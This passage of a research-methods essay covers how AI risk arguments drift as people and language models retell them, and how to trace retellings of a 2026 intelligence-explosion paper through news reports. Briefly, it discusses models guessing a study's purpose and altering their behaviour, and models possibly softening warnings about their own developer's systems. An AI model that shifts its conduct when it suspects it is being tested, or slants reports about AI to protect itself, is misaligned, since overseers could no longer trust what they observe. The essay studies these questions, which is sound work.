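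- Ask participants afterwards whether they used a model, and promise to pay them either way.
- Have several models retell the same source texts under the same instructions, and check whether suspicious retellings resemble theirs more than they resemble retellings written under supervision.
- Run some chains in a supervised room or as live conversations. If their results match the online chains, model use is unlikely to explain the findings.

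Software that operates a web browser can fill in a survey and imitate typing, so keystroke records will become less reliable. The supervised chains are expensive, but they are the only check described here that doesn't depend on the participant's honesty or on the current limits of models. The researcher should decide in advance how to treat suspected cases and report the results with and without the affected chains.

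### Debriefing

A participant at step 5 may leave believing that AI has a 90% chance of escaping within ten years, when the source text contained no deadline and the 90% referred to something else. A participant in a skeptical chain may leave believing that experts have ruled the danger out. Both deserve more of a correction than a sentence saying that some information may have been inaccurate.

Skeptical Science's *Debunking Handbook 2020* warns that people often keep relying on misinformation when they answer questions only indirectly related to it. A participant who accepts that the ten-year deadline was invented may still use it when deciding whether to study computer science.

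Showing people the source text is necessary but may not be enough. When Jagiello and Hills gave the original articles to the person at the sixth position, 20% of the statements in the next message were distorted, compared with 61% without the articles. But the messages were not significantly less negative. This suggests that people can correct their facts while keeping the slant, although 14 chains provide only weak evidence.

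In a good debriefing for the matched texts, the researcher would show the participant the source text beside the version they received and explain that earlier participants had changed it. The researcher would plainly acknowledge inventing Clara Weiss and the 90% figure, then show the matched argument for the other side and explain that experts disagree about the risk. The researcher should correct the changes and inventions without declaring either conclusion false, because the experiment provides no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

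Researchers should debrief participants as soon as they finish. In the triclosan experiment, the first participant could leave long before the last conversation, and a researcher might prefer to wait until the chain is complete so that nobody can warn later participants. In an online study whose participants don't know each other, that risk is too small to justify leaving someone misinformed for days. In a laboratory, the researcher can debrief people at once and ask them not to discuss the study until a stated date.

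Coding takes weeks, so nobody will have a full list of changes when a participant finishes. A team member should read each retelling before passing it on and note any obvious falsehoods for the debriefing. The reader must not edit the text, but should stop the chain if it contains something harmful, such as an accusation against a real person. A short follow-up a week later can check whether the correction lasted. It should ask about the claims themselves and a related question, such as whether hospitals should be allowed to use AI systems without supervision.

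## Running retelling chains with language models

Researchers don't have to recruit or debrief language models, so they can collect thousands of retellings before the first human chain ends. They may want to learn how models themselves retell arguments, or to use models as substitutes for human participants.

For the first purpose, the prompts should resemble requests that people really make. The second purpose requires data from people who retold the same texts under the same instructions, and a match in the overall direction of the results is not enough. When Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT a story from an earlier human experiment on gender stereotypes, it kept more of the stereotypical details than of the others, as people had over the whole chain. But in the early steps of the human chains, the details that contradicted the stereotype had survived better, so using ChatGPT to predict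 the first human retelling would have given the wrong direction.

A stricter test is to run retelling chains with both people and models on four pairs of source texts, work out how the two sets of results are related, and then use the models to predict the human results for four new pairs. The predictions should be more accurate than a simple rule such as "people keep the conclusion and drop the attribution". If they aren't, the models are still useful for finding confusing instructions before a human experiment, but they can't replace that experiment.

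### The basic procedure

1. Make a fresh call to the model for each step, containing only the prompt and the previous retelling. Turn off stored memory and web search, because a model that can look up the published argument may restore what earlier retellings lost.
2. Use the same prompt at every step, and save its exact wording along with any hidden system instructions.
3. Record the model's full version name, the date, the length limit and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words.
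4. Run many chains from each source text, and save every retelling.
5. Repeat everything with several models from different developers. At least one should be a model that anyone can download, so that others can rerun the study after a company retires its hosted version.

The default temperature is the sensible choice for the main experiment because most users never change it. At a temperature of zero, repeated chains may be nearly identical, so a hundred of them would provide little more information than one. Temperature can also affect the drift itself. In tests on one small model, Perez and colleagues found that a higher temperature strengthened the pull toward an attractor when the instructions were restrictive, but not when they were loose.

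The researcher has to decide beforehand what to do when a model refuses to retell a text or returns an empty answer. If a refusal is passed to the next call, the rest of the chain will be about the refusal. It is reasonable to retry once and end the chain if the retry also fails, as long as the study reports how often this happened for each side's texts. Retrying a call because the retelling was poor would remove the changes the study is meant to measure.

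Eight pairs of AI texts and eight pairs of control texts make 32 texts. Running ten 20-step chains per text on each of five models takes 32,000 calls. If the retellings stay near 150 words, the models read and write about 10 million words, which is modest for current systems. Coding the retellings is the larger task, but a judge that codes only steps 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 has 8,000 to read.

### A news story after 100 steps

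Ghafouri and Ferrara ran the most detailed study of this kind. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash at its default temperature and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each condition. Their first source text was an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating three libraries. They marked 26 elements in it, including names, sums of money, dates, quotations and hedges. The prompt told the model that the text came from an AI agent and asked it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

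The final texts were about 50 words long and retained an average of 8.8 elements. Nearly all of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the chains settled on a core of about nine elements. The name of the city survived in every chain, and the vote count survived in 30% of them. Half of the hedges disappeared after one step, and half of the percentages, quotations and other claims disappeared within three.

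Part of this loss comes from the prompt. A model asked to pick out the important parts of a story about libraries will probably leave out that the announcement came on a Tuesday. The same model might keep far more if asked to explain the story to a friend. The ranking of what survives is also based on very few examples, since the story contained only one place, one organisation and two hedges. Running a hundred chains gives a precise estimate of how well those two hedges survive, but not of how well hedges survive in general.

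Ghafouri and Ferrara added a final step in which the model prepared the text for a human reader, and the number of elements hardly changed. This is unsurprising because the story was invented, so a fresh call had no source for missing details such as the council's vote. With an AI risk argument, a model could restore missing premises from its training data, so model chains need new source texts and the completion test even more than human chains do.

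### Lost hedges and moderate confidence

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly certain. Their initial assertiveness scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the tentative texts had become more assertive and the assertive ones less so. All ten had averages close to 4.4, with a gap of 0.6 points between the highest and lowest.

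Half of the sweetener texts became less certain, which seems to conflict with the library story. If models drop hedges almost at once, every text should become more certain.

One explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. The first followed particular hedges from the source, while the second rated the tone of the whole text. A retelling can lose one hedge and gain another. If a model turns "the system will probably copy itself" into "the system may copy itself", the claim becomes weaker even though "probably" is gone. A coder who only checked for "probably" would record a lost hedge and might wrongly infer that confidence had grown.

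A hedge can also disappear together with the claim it belonged to. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the library chains turned tentative claims into firm ones, noting that many factual statements lasted longer than the hedges. But one of their two hedges was a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", and the items they marked as claims disappeared just as fast as the hedges did. If a chain dropped the whole warning, it didn't make the claim firmer. The codebook for AI arguments codes the claim and its hedge separately, so that a lost claim isn't mistaken for a firmer one.

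The average of 4.4 is also ambiguous. It may reflect the model's usual tone or what the model has learned about sweeteners. To tell these apart, a researcher could write similar sets of texts about a claim with overwhelming evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and about one with hardly any. If all the texts end near 4.4, the model tends to express moderate confidence whatever the claim. If the smoking texts end at 7, the model is adjusting the text to fit what it has learned. The difference matters for the AI debate because in the second case a chain would gradually replace the author's confidence in the danger with the model's.

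The sweetener texts also differed in content. The most extreme one claims that sweeteners have eliminated the need for sugar and calls doubt a delusion. A model that left out those two remarks would lower the score without softening anything else. Ghafouri and Ferrara also note that the most assertive texts lost more points than the most tentative ones gained, and interpret this as a stronger penalty for overclaiming. But the most assertive text started 2.8 points from the common endpoint and the most tentative one 2.0, so the most assertive text would move further if all texts ended in the same place.

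For AI arguments, researchers should write at least three versions of each text (tentative, moderate and certain) with the same premises. Coders can then record the original hedges, the new hedges and the overall assertiveness in the same chains. If researchers used only the moderate version, they might see little change.

### Arguments that share a text

Many articles about AI present a warning and a reassurance together. Ghafouri and Ferrara used two texts to test what happens to competing arguments, one about housing and one about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Each text contained two arguments for and two against, with one strong and one weak argument on each side. A strong argument was one that people readily think of and find persuasive.

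When all four arguments were in the same text, the strong ones kept 25% of their key terms after 100 steps and the weak ones 14%. Arguments for and against survived about equally well. When each argument was retold in its own chain, the advantage of the strong ones shrank to 4 percentage points for housing and was slightly reversed for the university speaker. So strength seemed to help mainly when arguments shared a text.

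The evidence for that last conclusion is weaker than one would expect from 800 separate chains. Competition lowered the scores of weak arguments by an average of 15 points and strong ones by 3, but there were only four arguments of each kind, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The score also counts specific words, so a retelling that uses "rents" instead of "housing costs" may lose credit even if it preserves the point.

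A study of AI arguments can repeat the design with better coding. The researcher would run chains with the risk text alone, the skeptical text alone, and both together in random order. People should rate the strength of each argument beforehand. Otherwise, a researcher who pairs a familiar warning with an obscure reassurance may conclude that the model favours warnings when it only favours familiar arguments.

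Researchers should also test which premises within a single argument a model keeps when it shortens the risk text. The model may keep the striking claim that the system copies itself but drop the dull claim about what customers pay for. The argument would then no longer explain why anyone builds such systems.

Balanced texts can also change in form. In a text that set out three perspectives on data privacy, fewer than one of the three survived on average, although this measure too relied on keywords. The share of texts that acknowledged trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. Phrases such as "some observers suggest" gave way to language about frameworks and key principles. If the same happens to a report of the dispute between Yampolskiy and LeCun, readers may see only a list of "challenges in AI control" and not learn that the two men disagree. Coders should treat each "X argues" as a unit, because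 it signals that a claim is in dispute.

### Threats and tone

Two findings lead to opposite expectations about how warnings change in retelling. In the first, Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT consumer reports that mixed neutral statements, ordinary complaints and threats, such as a shoe strap that could cause sprained ankles. The threats survived much better than the rest. They also gave it ambiguous stories, including one in which a man takes an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. The retellings usually resolved the ambiguity negatively. On this evidence, retelling should preserve the danger described in a risk argument and perhaps add to it.

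Ghafouri and Ferrara found something close to the reverse when a model wrote for people. They ran chains that began with emotional posts about leaving a job. After 100 steps addressed to other AI agents, 96% of the anxious posts still came across as anxious. They then asked the model to share the text with a human reader. After that one step, 27% still did, and 55% had become hopeful. The share of angry posts that still came across as angry fell from 94% to 59%.

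Both findings can be true, because a model could report every danger in an AI risk argument and still finish with a cheerful paragraph about how researchers are working on them. The findings may also differ because the studies used different models, three years apart, and because a post about a new job has an obvious hopeful side that human extinction lacks. The researcher should code the threats and the tone separately, and randomly vary whether the prompt addresses a person or another model. If warnings turn hopeful only when a person is the audience, chains addressed to AI agents would not show the change that readers are most likely to see.

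### How much freedom the prompt gives

Perez and colleagues compared instructions to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, and to continue it. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 human-written starting texts, and repeated each combination five times. After each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They considered an attractor stronger when a text's final value on one of these measures depended less on its starting value.

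Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. The effect was strongest when models were told to "continue" a text and weakest when they were told to "rephrase" it, and another experiment that varied only the amount of freedom confirmed the pattern. Texts got shorter in chains of GPT-3.5 but longer in chains of GPT-4o mini. One model looked less toxic than another after one step but more toxic after nine, so even a careful test of a single step can rank models in the wrong order.

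All six models are now old, and the four measurements don't cover premises. The finding about freedom is still useful because it probably applies to arguments. A model asked for "a post inspired by this argument" has more room to fall back on its usual way of discussing AI than a model asked to restate the argument. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one asked for a post and the other for a paraphrase.

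The length of the chain also matters. Acerbi and Stubbersfield told ChatGPT to shorten each story and allowed it to leave things out. Most of the change came in the first of three steps, and they concluded that a single summary was enough to show the biases. That may hold for a prompt that mainly removes material, but in Ghafouri and Ferrara's privacy experiment, the language of frameworks kept building up over all 100 steps. About 20 steps should be enough to see most omissions, with a few longer chains to look for slow changes in style. The first five steps deserve the most attention because retellings rarely pass through a hundred models in real life.

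A few words in the prompt can make a large difference to how much a message drifts. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports a rerun of an earlier telephone-game experiment whose prompt asked models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The team ran 20 messages through chains of 15 steps, five times each, with and without that phrase. Without it, similarity to the original fell faster, by an estimated 0.011 more per step on a scale where identical texts score 1, or roughly 0.15 more over a chain.

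In a third version, the prompt asked for messages "as inaccurately as possible". The team found no statistically significant difference between these chains and the ones with no instruction about accuracy. The p-value was 0.079, which leaves room for a real difference, and a similarity score can miss a reversed meaning, so the result doesn't show that models are as inaccurate by default as they are on purpose. The rerun used a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024. Newer models may be more accurate without being told to be, so the 0.011 may not apply to them.

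The audit team treats the request for accuracy as a flaw because it hides what the models would otherwise do. For a study of models, it is better to treat it as a condition. Some users ask for an accurate summary and others just ask for a summary, and both groups would like to know what they get. A good set of prompts for AI arguments would be:

- **Main condition.** The instruction from the human chains, to explain the argument to a friend, so that the results are comparable.
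- **Accuracy condition.** The same prompt with a request to be as accurate as possible.
- **Post condition.** "Write a short social media post based on this argument." This gives the model more freedom and resembles a common use.

The prompts should not mention a chain, ask for "the important parts" or demand a shorter text. If retellings shrink anyway, the study needs direct summaries like those used for the human chains. The researcher should also run two or three rewordings of the main prompt. If changing "describe" to "explain" changes which side drifts more, the finding reflects the prompt's wording rather than the arguments.

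### Memory and personas

The full PIMMUR audit covered 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. Its six principles concern whether the simulated people have varied backgrounds, interact, remember, act without being steered, and remain unaware of the study's purpose, and whether they are compared with real human data. The principles apply to claims about human society, and the team explicitly exempts studies of how groups of AI systems behave. A researcher can therefore ignore most of them when studying how models retell arguments, but not when using models to stand in for people.

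*The PIMMUR Principles* criticises chains in which each model merely paraphrases the text it is given, and names the experiment by Perez and colleagues as an example. People absorb a message, connect it with what they already believe and repeat it later. A fresh model call does none of this and has the complete text available while writing, so the natural human comparison is with participants who could see the text rather than those who wrote from memory.

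To imitate memory, a researcher could have the model read the text, write private notes, and retell the argument in a new call from the notes alone. But writing the notes is itself a retelling, so a five-step chain would contain ten steps, and a hedge cut while summarising would look like one that was forgotten. The researcher should therefore save and code the notes as well. There is also no reason to expect a model to leave out of its notes what a person would forget, so only the human data can show whether the imitation works.

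Giving the models different backgrounds can also bias the simulation. An instruction such as "You are a nurse aged 52" adds variety, but "You distrust warnings about technology" comes close to dictating the result. In the audit, six recent models classified about half of all prompts as steering the simulation toward the behaviour under study. The prompts in one experiment on fake news included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Deleting that instruction reduced the share of simulated people who believed the fake news from 56% to 33%.

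A study of how skeptics retell a risk argument can legitimately assign the model a skeptical opinion, but the instruction should describe only that opinion, not how to treat the argument. For example, "You think AI takeover is very unlikely" is acceptable, but adding "and tend to play down such claims" prescribes the behavior the study is meant to measure.

### Does the model guess the purpose?

In the audit's guessing test, the six models identified a study's purpose in 65.2% of cases. An answer counted as correct only if it named the phenomenon and described how it works. Older models scored 50.8% in an earlier pilot, and *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the rise to more capable models. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from differences between the studies tested.

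Guessing an experiment's purpose matters only if it changes what the model writes, and there is some evidence that it can. In a simulation of friendships and enmities, models named the relevant theory in their written reasoning and then behaved as it predicts. When the researchers redesigned the experiment to hide the theory, the predicted pattern became much less common, although the redesign also changed several other things.

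Retelling prompts are easy to recognise if they mention passing a message to "the next agent". The researcher can check a prompt in three ways:

- In separate sessions, show the prompt and a source text to each model in the study, and ask what a researcher might be testing. Ask about 20 times per model, since a single answer may be luck.
- Where the model produces written reasoning, search it for phrases such as "telephone game" or "experiment".
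- Run some chains in which the prompt states the purpose outright. If these retellings lose the same units as the others, it hardly matters whether the model guessed.

The third check is the most informative, because a model that can name the purpose when asked may not consider it while explaining an argument to a friend. The separate sessions can show only that a model is able to guess the purpose, not that it did so during the retelling.

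### Arguments about systems like the reteller

When a language model retells an AI risk argument, it describes the possible behaviour of systems like itself, and its training may have shaped how it does this. Developers, which have their own interest in the subject, train models to be helpful and to avoid alarming or harmful answers, and they may also have trained them specifically on how to discuss AI safety. A model might add reassurance to a warning, or the reverse, without being prompted to.

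Perez and colleagues provide indirect evidence that training of this kind can move the endpoint of a chain. They compared two models trained to follow instructions with their "base" versions, which had only been trained to predict text. The instruction-trained versions drifted toward shorter and more difficult texts, and their pull toward non-toxic language seemed stronger. A researcher could run the same comparison on risk and skeptical texts. If the base model changes both kinds of text in the same way and the instruction-trained version softens only the risk texts, the instruction training is the likely cause. Base models don't reliably follow requests, so the comparison needs a format they can continue, such as the source text followed by "In other words:".

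None of these chain studies measured what its models say when asked about AI risk. A drift study should therefore collect these answers for every model version it uses. The researcher can ask, in separate, fresh calls, how far the model agrees that the danger of permanently losing control of advanced AI is serious and how far it agrees that the danger is slight. A model that agrees with both statements has a tendency to agree rather than a clear position. Each question needs several wordings and many repetitions. The answers are useful if they predict how the model changes an argument, even if they aren't sincere beliefs.

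With only a handful of models, a model's stated views will predict its drift only roughly. Among six models, the correlation between the two would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and models from the same developer are hardly independent. Comparing successive versions of one model whose answers about AI risk have changed would be more convincing, although the versions will also differ in other ways.

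### Swapping AI for another technology

A direct test for special treatment of AI is to keep the argument and replace the technology. Engineered microbes are a reasonable substitute, since companies make them and they could spread. The swap is harder than it sounds. P3 of the risk text states that the system will copy itself because its owners would otherwise switch it off. A microbe doesn't plan, so the reason makes no sense for it. Both versions need a premise that is true to either technology:

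| | AI version | Microbe version |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | If one of these systems learns a goal that its developers did not intend, there is a 90% chance that the checks its owners run will miss the problem. | If one of these microbes develops a trait that its developers did not intend, there is a 90% chance that the checks its owners run will miss the problem. |
| P3 | The system will then stay in use, and it will probably spread beyond its owners' control, because nobody will be looking for the fault. | The microbe will then stay in use, and it will probably spread beyond its owners' control, because nobody will be looking for the fault. |

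The new P3 leaves out the most distinctive part of the AI argument, that a capable system has reasons to resist shutdown. The test can therefore detect special treatment of AI as a subject, but not special treatment of that idea. Grace's version of the argument about corporations would keep the idea, because corporations pursue goals and resist being dissolved, but many readers find its conclusion implausible.

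The skeptical text needs the same swap, and people should retell all four texts too. Suppose models retell the AI warning with 10 percentage points less fidelity than the AI reassurance, but retell the two microbe texts with equal fidelity. The gap may reflect a bias in favour of AI, but if people show the same pattern with a gap of 5 points, about half of the models' gap may come from the texts or from a reaction that models share with people. The remaining 5 points need an explanation specific to models.

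Even then, the result would not show that a model is protecting itself, because its training data may contain more rebuttals of AI warnings than of warnings about microbes. To test self-reference more directly, the researcher can keep AI as the subject but vary the kind of system, so that one text is about language models and another about the software that steers warehouse robots. Other versions could name the model's own developer, a rival or an invented company. If a model softens warnings about its own developer's systems but repeats the same warnings about a rival's, readers would want to know, whatever the cause.

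### Chains of people and models

Real arguments often pass through both people and language models. For example, a person might read a model's summary and describe it to a colleague, who then has another model turn the idea into a memo. Neither Ghafouri and Ferrara nor Perez and colleagues included people in their chains, and both name mixed chains as a subject for later research.

The simplest useful design changes one link. Forty chains begin with two people each. At the third step, the researcher gives the second person's retelling to both a person and a model, creating two branches. Each branch then continues with two more people. Since the branches share a history, any systematic difference comes from the third link. Comparing them at step 3 shows what the model changed, and comparing them at step 5 shows whether the change lasted. This design needs 280 participants, compared with 200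 for forty ordinary five-step chains.

The order of people and models may also matter. Suppose a person keeps 70% of the units in any text and a model keeps 90%. If the two losses are independent, 63% of the units should survive in either order. A different result would be worth investigating. People might remember more of a model's text because it is well organised, or a model given a person's muddled version of the risk argument might fill in the standard premises, which would raise retention.

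People and models should receive the same instruction and word limit, since models can easily write more than a participant would type. The researcher also has to decide whether to tell participants that a model wrote the text they are reading. Participants might discount an AI's reassurance about AI, or take its warning unusually seriously. Hiding the origin gives a cleaner measure of the text's own effect. Telling a random half of the participants lets the researcher measure the label's effect, and the other half should learn the origin in the debriefing.

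These chains can also help researchers account for participants in the human experiment who secretly use a chatbot. If one model link barely changes the final retellings, undetected chatbot use is unlikely to explain the main result. If the link restores lost premises or pulls every text toward moderate confidence, the researcher can look for these changes in suspicious chains and estimate how far a given rate of chatbot use would shift the averages.

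## Tracing retellings in published texts

In a chain experiment, the researcher decides who reads what, but nobody records this for published texts. The researcher therefore has to reconstruct the lineage, the line of descent from a source text to its later retellings, before coding anything. A mistake in the lineage affects every later result. For example, if a journalist worked from a press release, a researcher who compares the article with the original paper will attribute the press officer's changes to the journalist.

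### The procedure

1. Choose a source text and save a dated copy, along with every other version its authors released, such as a summary, a press release or a translation.
2. Gather candidate retellings from news archives, podcast transcripts, forums, citation indexes and the records of hearings. Search for the title and the authors' names, in several languages. A search for "extinction" would find only the retellings that kept the word. Record every search and set a closing date.
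3. Look for evidence of descent: a link or a named credit, a quotation, or distinctive wording.
4. Put the retellings in order of publication, using a single time zone.
5. Code each retelling against the source and against its apparent parent. Code headlines separately, since reporters often don't write their own.

Links and credits are the best evidence of where a retelling came from. Written testimony at hearings often has footnotes, but podcast guests tend to say "I saw a study", so tracing a spoken retelling usually depends on comparing its wording with that of possible sources.

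If two articles quote the same sentence from a paper, each writer may have taken it directly from the paper. A shared error or addition is better evidence of a link between the articles, because two writers are unlikely to invent the same one separately. Editors of medieval manuscripts use this reasoning to work out which copies descend from which.

The researcher should grade each link as documented, probable or unknown, then run the analysis once with only the documented links and again with the probable ones included.

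### Finding quotations and paraphrases

Software can do much of the searching. In *Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle* (2009), Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg followed short quotations through about 90 million news articles and blog posts from the 2008 US presidential campaign. Their program linked each phrase to longer phrases that nearly contained it, then cut the weakest links until each group of variants led to a single long version. They found that attention to a phrase typically peaked in blogs about 2.5 hours after it peaked in the news media.

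This method can find a quotation even after someone has changed a few words, but it can't show who copied whom. It also treats the longest version as the root of the group, which is wrong if a later writer added words.

Most retellings paraphrase, so tracing them requires a different tool. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Texts*, paired sentences reporting findings in scientific papers with sentences from news stories and tweets, producing about 6,000 pairs. People rated how similar the information in each pair was, and the researchers trained models to predict the ratings. A researcher can use such a model to rank the sentences in an article by how well they match a source unit, then have a person check the top few.

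If the cut-off score is too high, the software will discard the retellings that changed the argument most, and retellings will look more faithful than they are. The researcher should read a random sample of the rejected articles to see what the software missed.

### A collection of podcast arguments

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues provides a large set of arguments that drift researchers could build on. It covers the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models and a deciding third then extracted conclusions, premises and the links between them from each summary. A separate program checked the output against the rules for premises and links, and sent faulty output back for repair.

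This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content. But they worked from the summaries, so their review doesn't show whether the summaries had dropped any of the guests' hedges. This limitation is minor for mapping the debate but serious for studying drift, because a summary is itself a retelling.

Most of the conclusions (76%) rest on at least one implicit premise. Guests left about a third of their causal premises unstated, but they stated about 95% of their forecasts and 91% of their factual premises. Pessimistic conclusions averaged 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic and 5.33 for neutral ones. Pessimistic arguments were still about half a premise longer than neutral ones after the researchers controlled for topic, profession, gender and time. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists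 on this podcast may have felt they had to argue at greater length.

The collection has 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the models classified 82% of these 9,182 pairs as conflicting. The researchers then looked for the roots of each conflict, meaning disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

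| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 39% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 17% |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what will happen and what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. A retelling that keeps an argument's facts and values but drops its causal premises may leave out what the two sides dispute.

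The study does not measure drift, because it compares speakers without tracing where they got their arguments. Twelve of the guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. They may have read the same book, heard one another or reached the idea independently. To measure drift, a researcher would also have to identify a source text for each argument, find evidence that the speaker drew on it, and code each unit for fidelity using the transcript instead of the summary.

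The podcast host's retellings are a convenient place to start. Koçak and colleagues extracted only what the guests said, but when the host puts an earlier guest's argument to a later one, he retells an argument whose source and date are known. A researcher could collect these retellings and compare each with the earlier transcript. Guests who appeared more than once are also useful because they show how people revise their own arguments.

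### Asking writers what they used

Some links leave no trace in the text, as when a reporter talks to an author on the phone or reads a rival's article without crediting it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* suggests a way to investigate such links, though it had a different purpose. It uses topic models, which group texts by recurring subjects, to analyse newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. It also draws on interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, which covered the topics, how they related to each other and how they had changed.

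The researchers sorted what they found into three debates: whether AI develops by design or through capabilities that emerge from scale, whether a system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow AI development. These categories are broad, so an article saying that AI *will* escape control would probably fall under the same topic as one saying that it *might*.

The combination of text and interviews is still worth copying. A lineage researcher can reconstruct from the texts which retelling came from which, then ask each writer which documents they had read and whom they had spoken to. Writers should answer before they see the reconstruction, so that it doesn't prompt them. The researcher should ask within a few weeks, while writers still remember, and should ask editors about the headlines. Some writers won't want to admit that they relied on a competitor, so the researcher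 shouldn't treat a denial as conclusive.

### A paper on an intelligence explosion

A recent paper shows how much can change within days. On 28 September 2026, 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a warning about AI systems that do AI research and development (R&D). They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and write that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

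Four news reports appeared within about nine hours of each other:

- Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, for Axios
- Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), from Brazil
- Stan (2026), in *"The window for action may close"*, for The Next Web
- 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, for the South Korean site iNews24

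The table compares how they reported two of the paper's claims. The Portuguese and Korean passages are paraphrased in English.

| Text | When AI will automate research projects that last months | The worst result of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest they "will be automated by mid-2028" | "Could potentially lead" to marginalization or extinction, at the extreme |
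| Olson | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exame | Projections cited in the paper suggest AI may do so by mid-2028 | Could lead to marginalization or extinction, at the extreme |
| Stan | Some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could do so by mid-2028 | Could lead to marginalization or extinction, at the extreme |
| 정 | The researchers think AI could mostly do so within two years | Could lead to extinction, at the extreme |

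Stan kept "tentative" and weakened "will" to "could". Exame dropped "tentative" but also softened the verb. A coder who looked only for the missing hedge would record the claim as stronger, even though the softer verb offsets at least part of that change.

정 removed any mention of extrapolation and presented the forecast as the researchers' own view. "Within two years" sounds more urgent than "by mid-2028", but it allows about three more months. Anyone who repeats the phrase unchanged in March 2027 will also move the date to March 2029. A more serious change is the removal of "marginalization" from the worst outcome, "marginalization or extinction". This makes the claim stronger, because the original would be true if people survived without power. 정 also puts the shortened version in quotation marks.

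Olson mentions neither claim, but his article shows a different problem. Near the top, he writes that the authors say self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, he reports that they consider it "far from certain" and lists obstacles. The whole article is fair, but anyone who stops reading early gets a much stronger claim. Coders should therefore record both the first version of a claim and the article's overall impression.

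A third claim, from Chan and colleagues, depends on several conditions. They use a number, *r*, for how well the growth of automated research labour overcomes diminishing returns. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, and existing estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI had fully automated R&D, *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would be ten times today's within about a year and a half.

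Exame kept the condition that no bottlenecks get in the way but left out full automation, so its readers could easily start counting the year and a half from now. Qubit's Hungarian report, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), kept "after full automation" but left out the condition about bottlenecks. Both reports repeat the tenfold speed-up, the year and a half and the five weeks, so a coder has to treat each condition as a separate unit to notice what is missing.

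Not every retelling strengthened the claims, either. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* reported in Spanish that the evidence was preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and that the authors didn't call an explosion inevitable. A few articles from a single week can't show which pattern is more common.

### Who copied whom

On the same day, the research organisation GovAI published a summary of the paper under the same title, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The summary warns of "AI-enabled pandemics" and of systems that "marginalize humanity", but it doesn't mention extinction.

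InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report, follows this summary closely, including the pandemics, and credits Axios for the obstacles to an intelligence explosion. The summary had already left extinction out of the passage on losing control, so a researcher who compared InfoCom's report only with the paper would wrongly conclude that InfoCom had cut it. Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca* does not credit the summary but repeats its comparison of Anthropic's 26% in August with just 1% "five months earlier". Chan and colleagues name the months instead, so the Key4biz article probably descends from the summary.

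When several retellings share a parent, comparing them can show who made a change. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) and HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* both name The Guardian as their source. Both report that AI writes 80% of Anthropic's code, where the paper has "over 80%", so The Guardian's article probably omitted "over". MK.ru also changes the "intelligence explosion" in the paper's closing warning to an "information explosion". HotNews.ro has the right phrase, so the error almost certainly arose in the Russian retelling.

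The Korean reports show why counting articles can mislead. 세계일보's *주요 AI연구자 22명 "AI 지능폭발 임박…통제 못하면 인류멸망"* credits the news agency Yonhap, and SBS's *주요 AI연구자 22명 "AI, '지능 폭발' 가능성…통제 상실하면 인류 소외나 멸망"* has nearly identical text. The intelligence explosion is "imminent" in the first headline and a "possibility" in the second. The articles are one retelling with two headlines, so treating them as independent would count every change in the shared text twice.

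The agency also describes months-long projects as "complex" and expects AI to automate them within two years. 정's report makes both changes and includes the same remark that Dawn Song, one of the authors, made to The Wall Street Journal. He may have used Yonhap's text, or he and Yonhap may both have used a third. The shared changes make a connection likely but don't show which text, if either, drew on the other.

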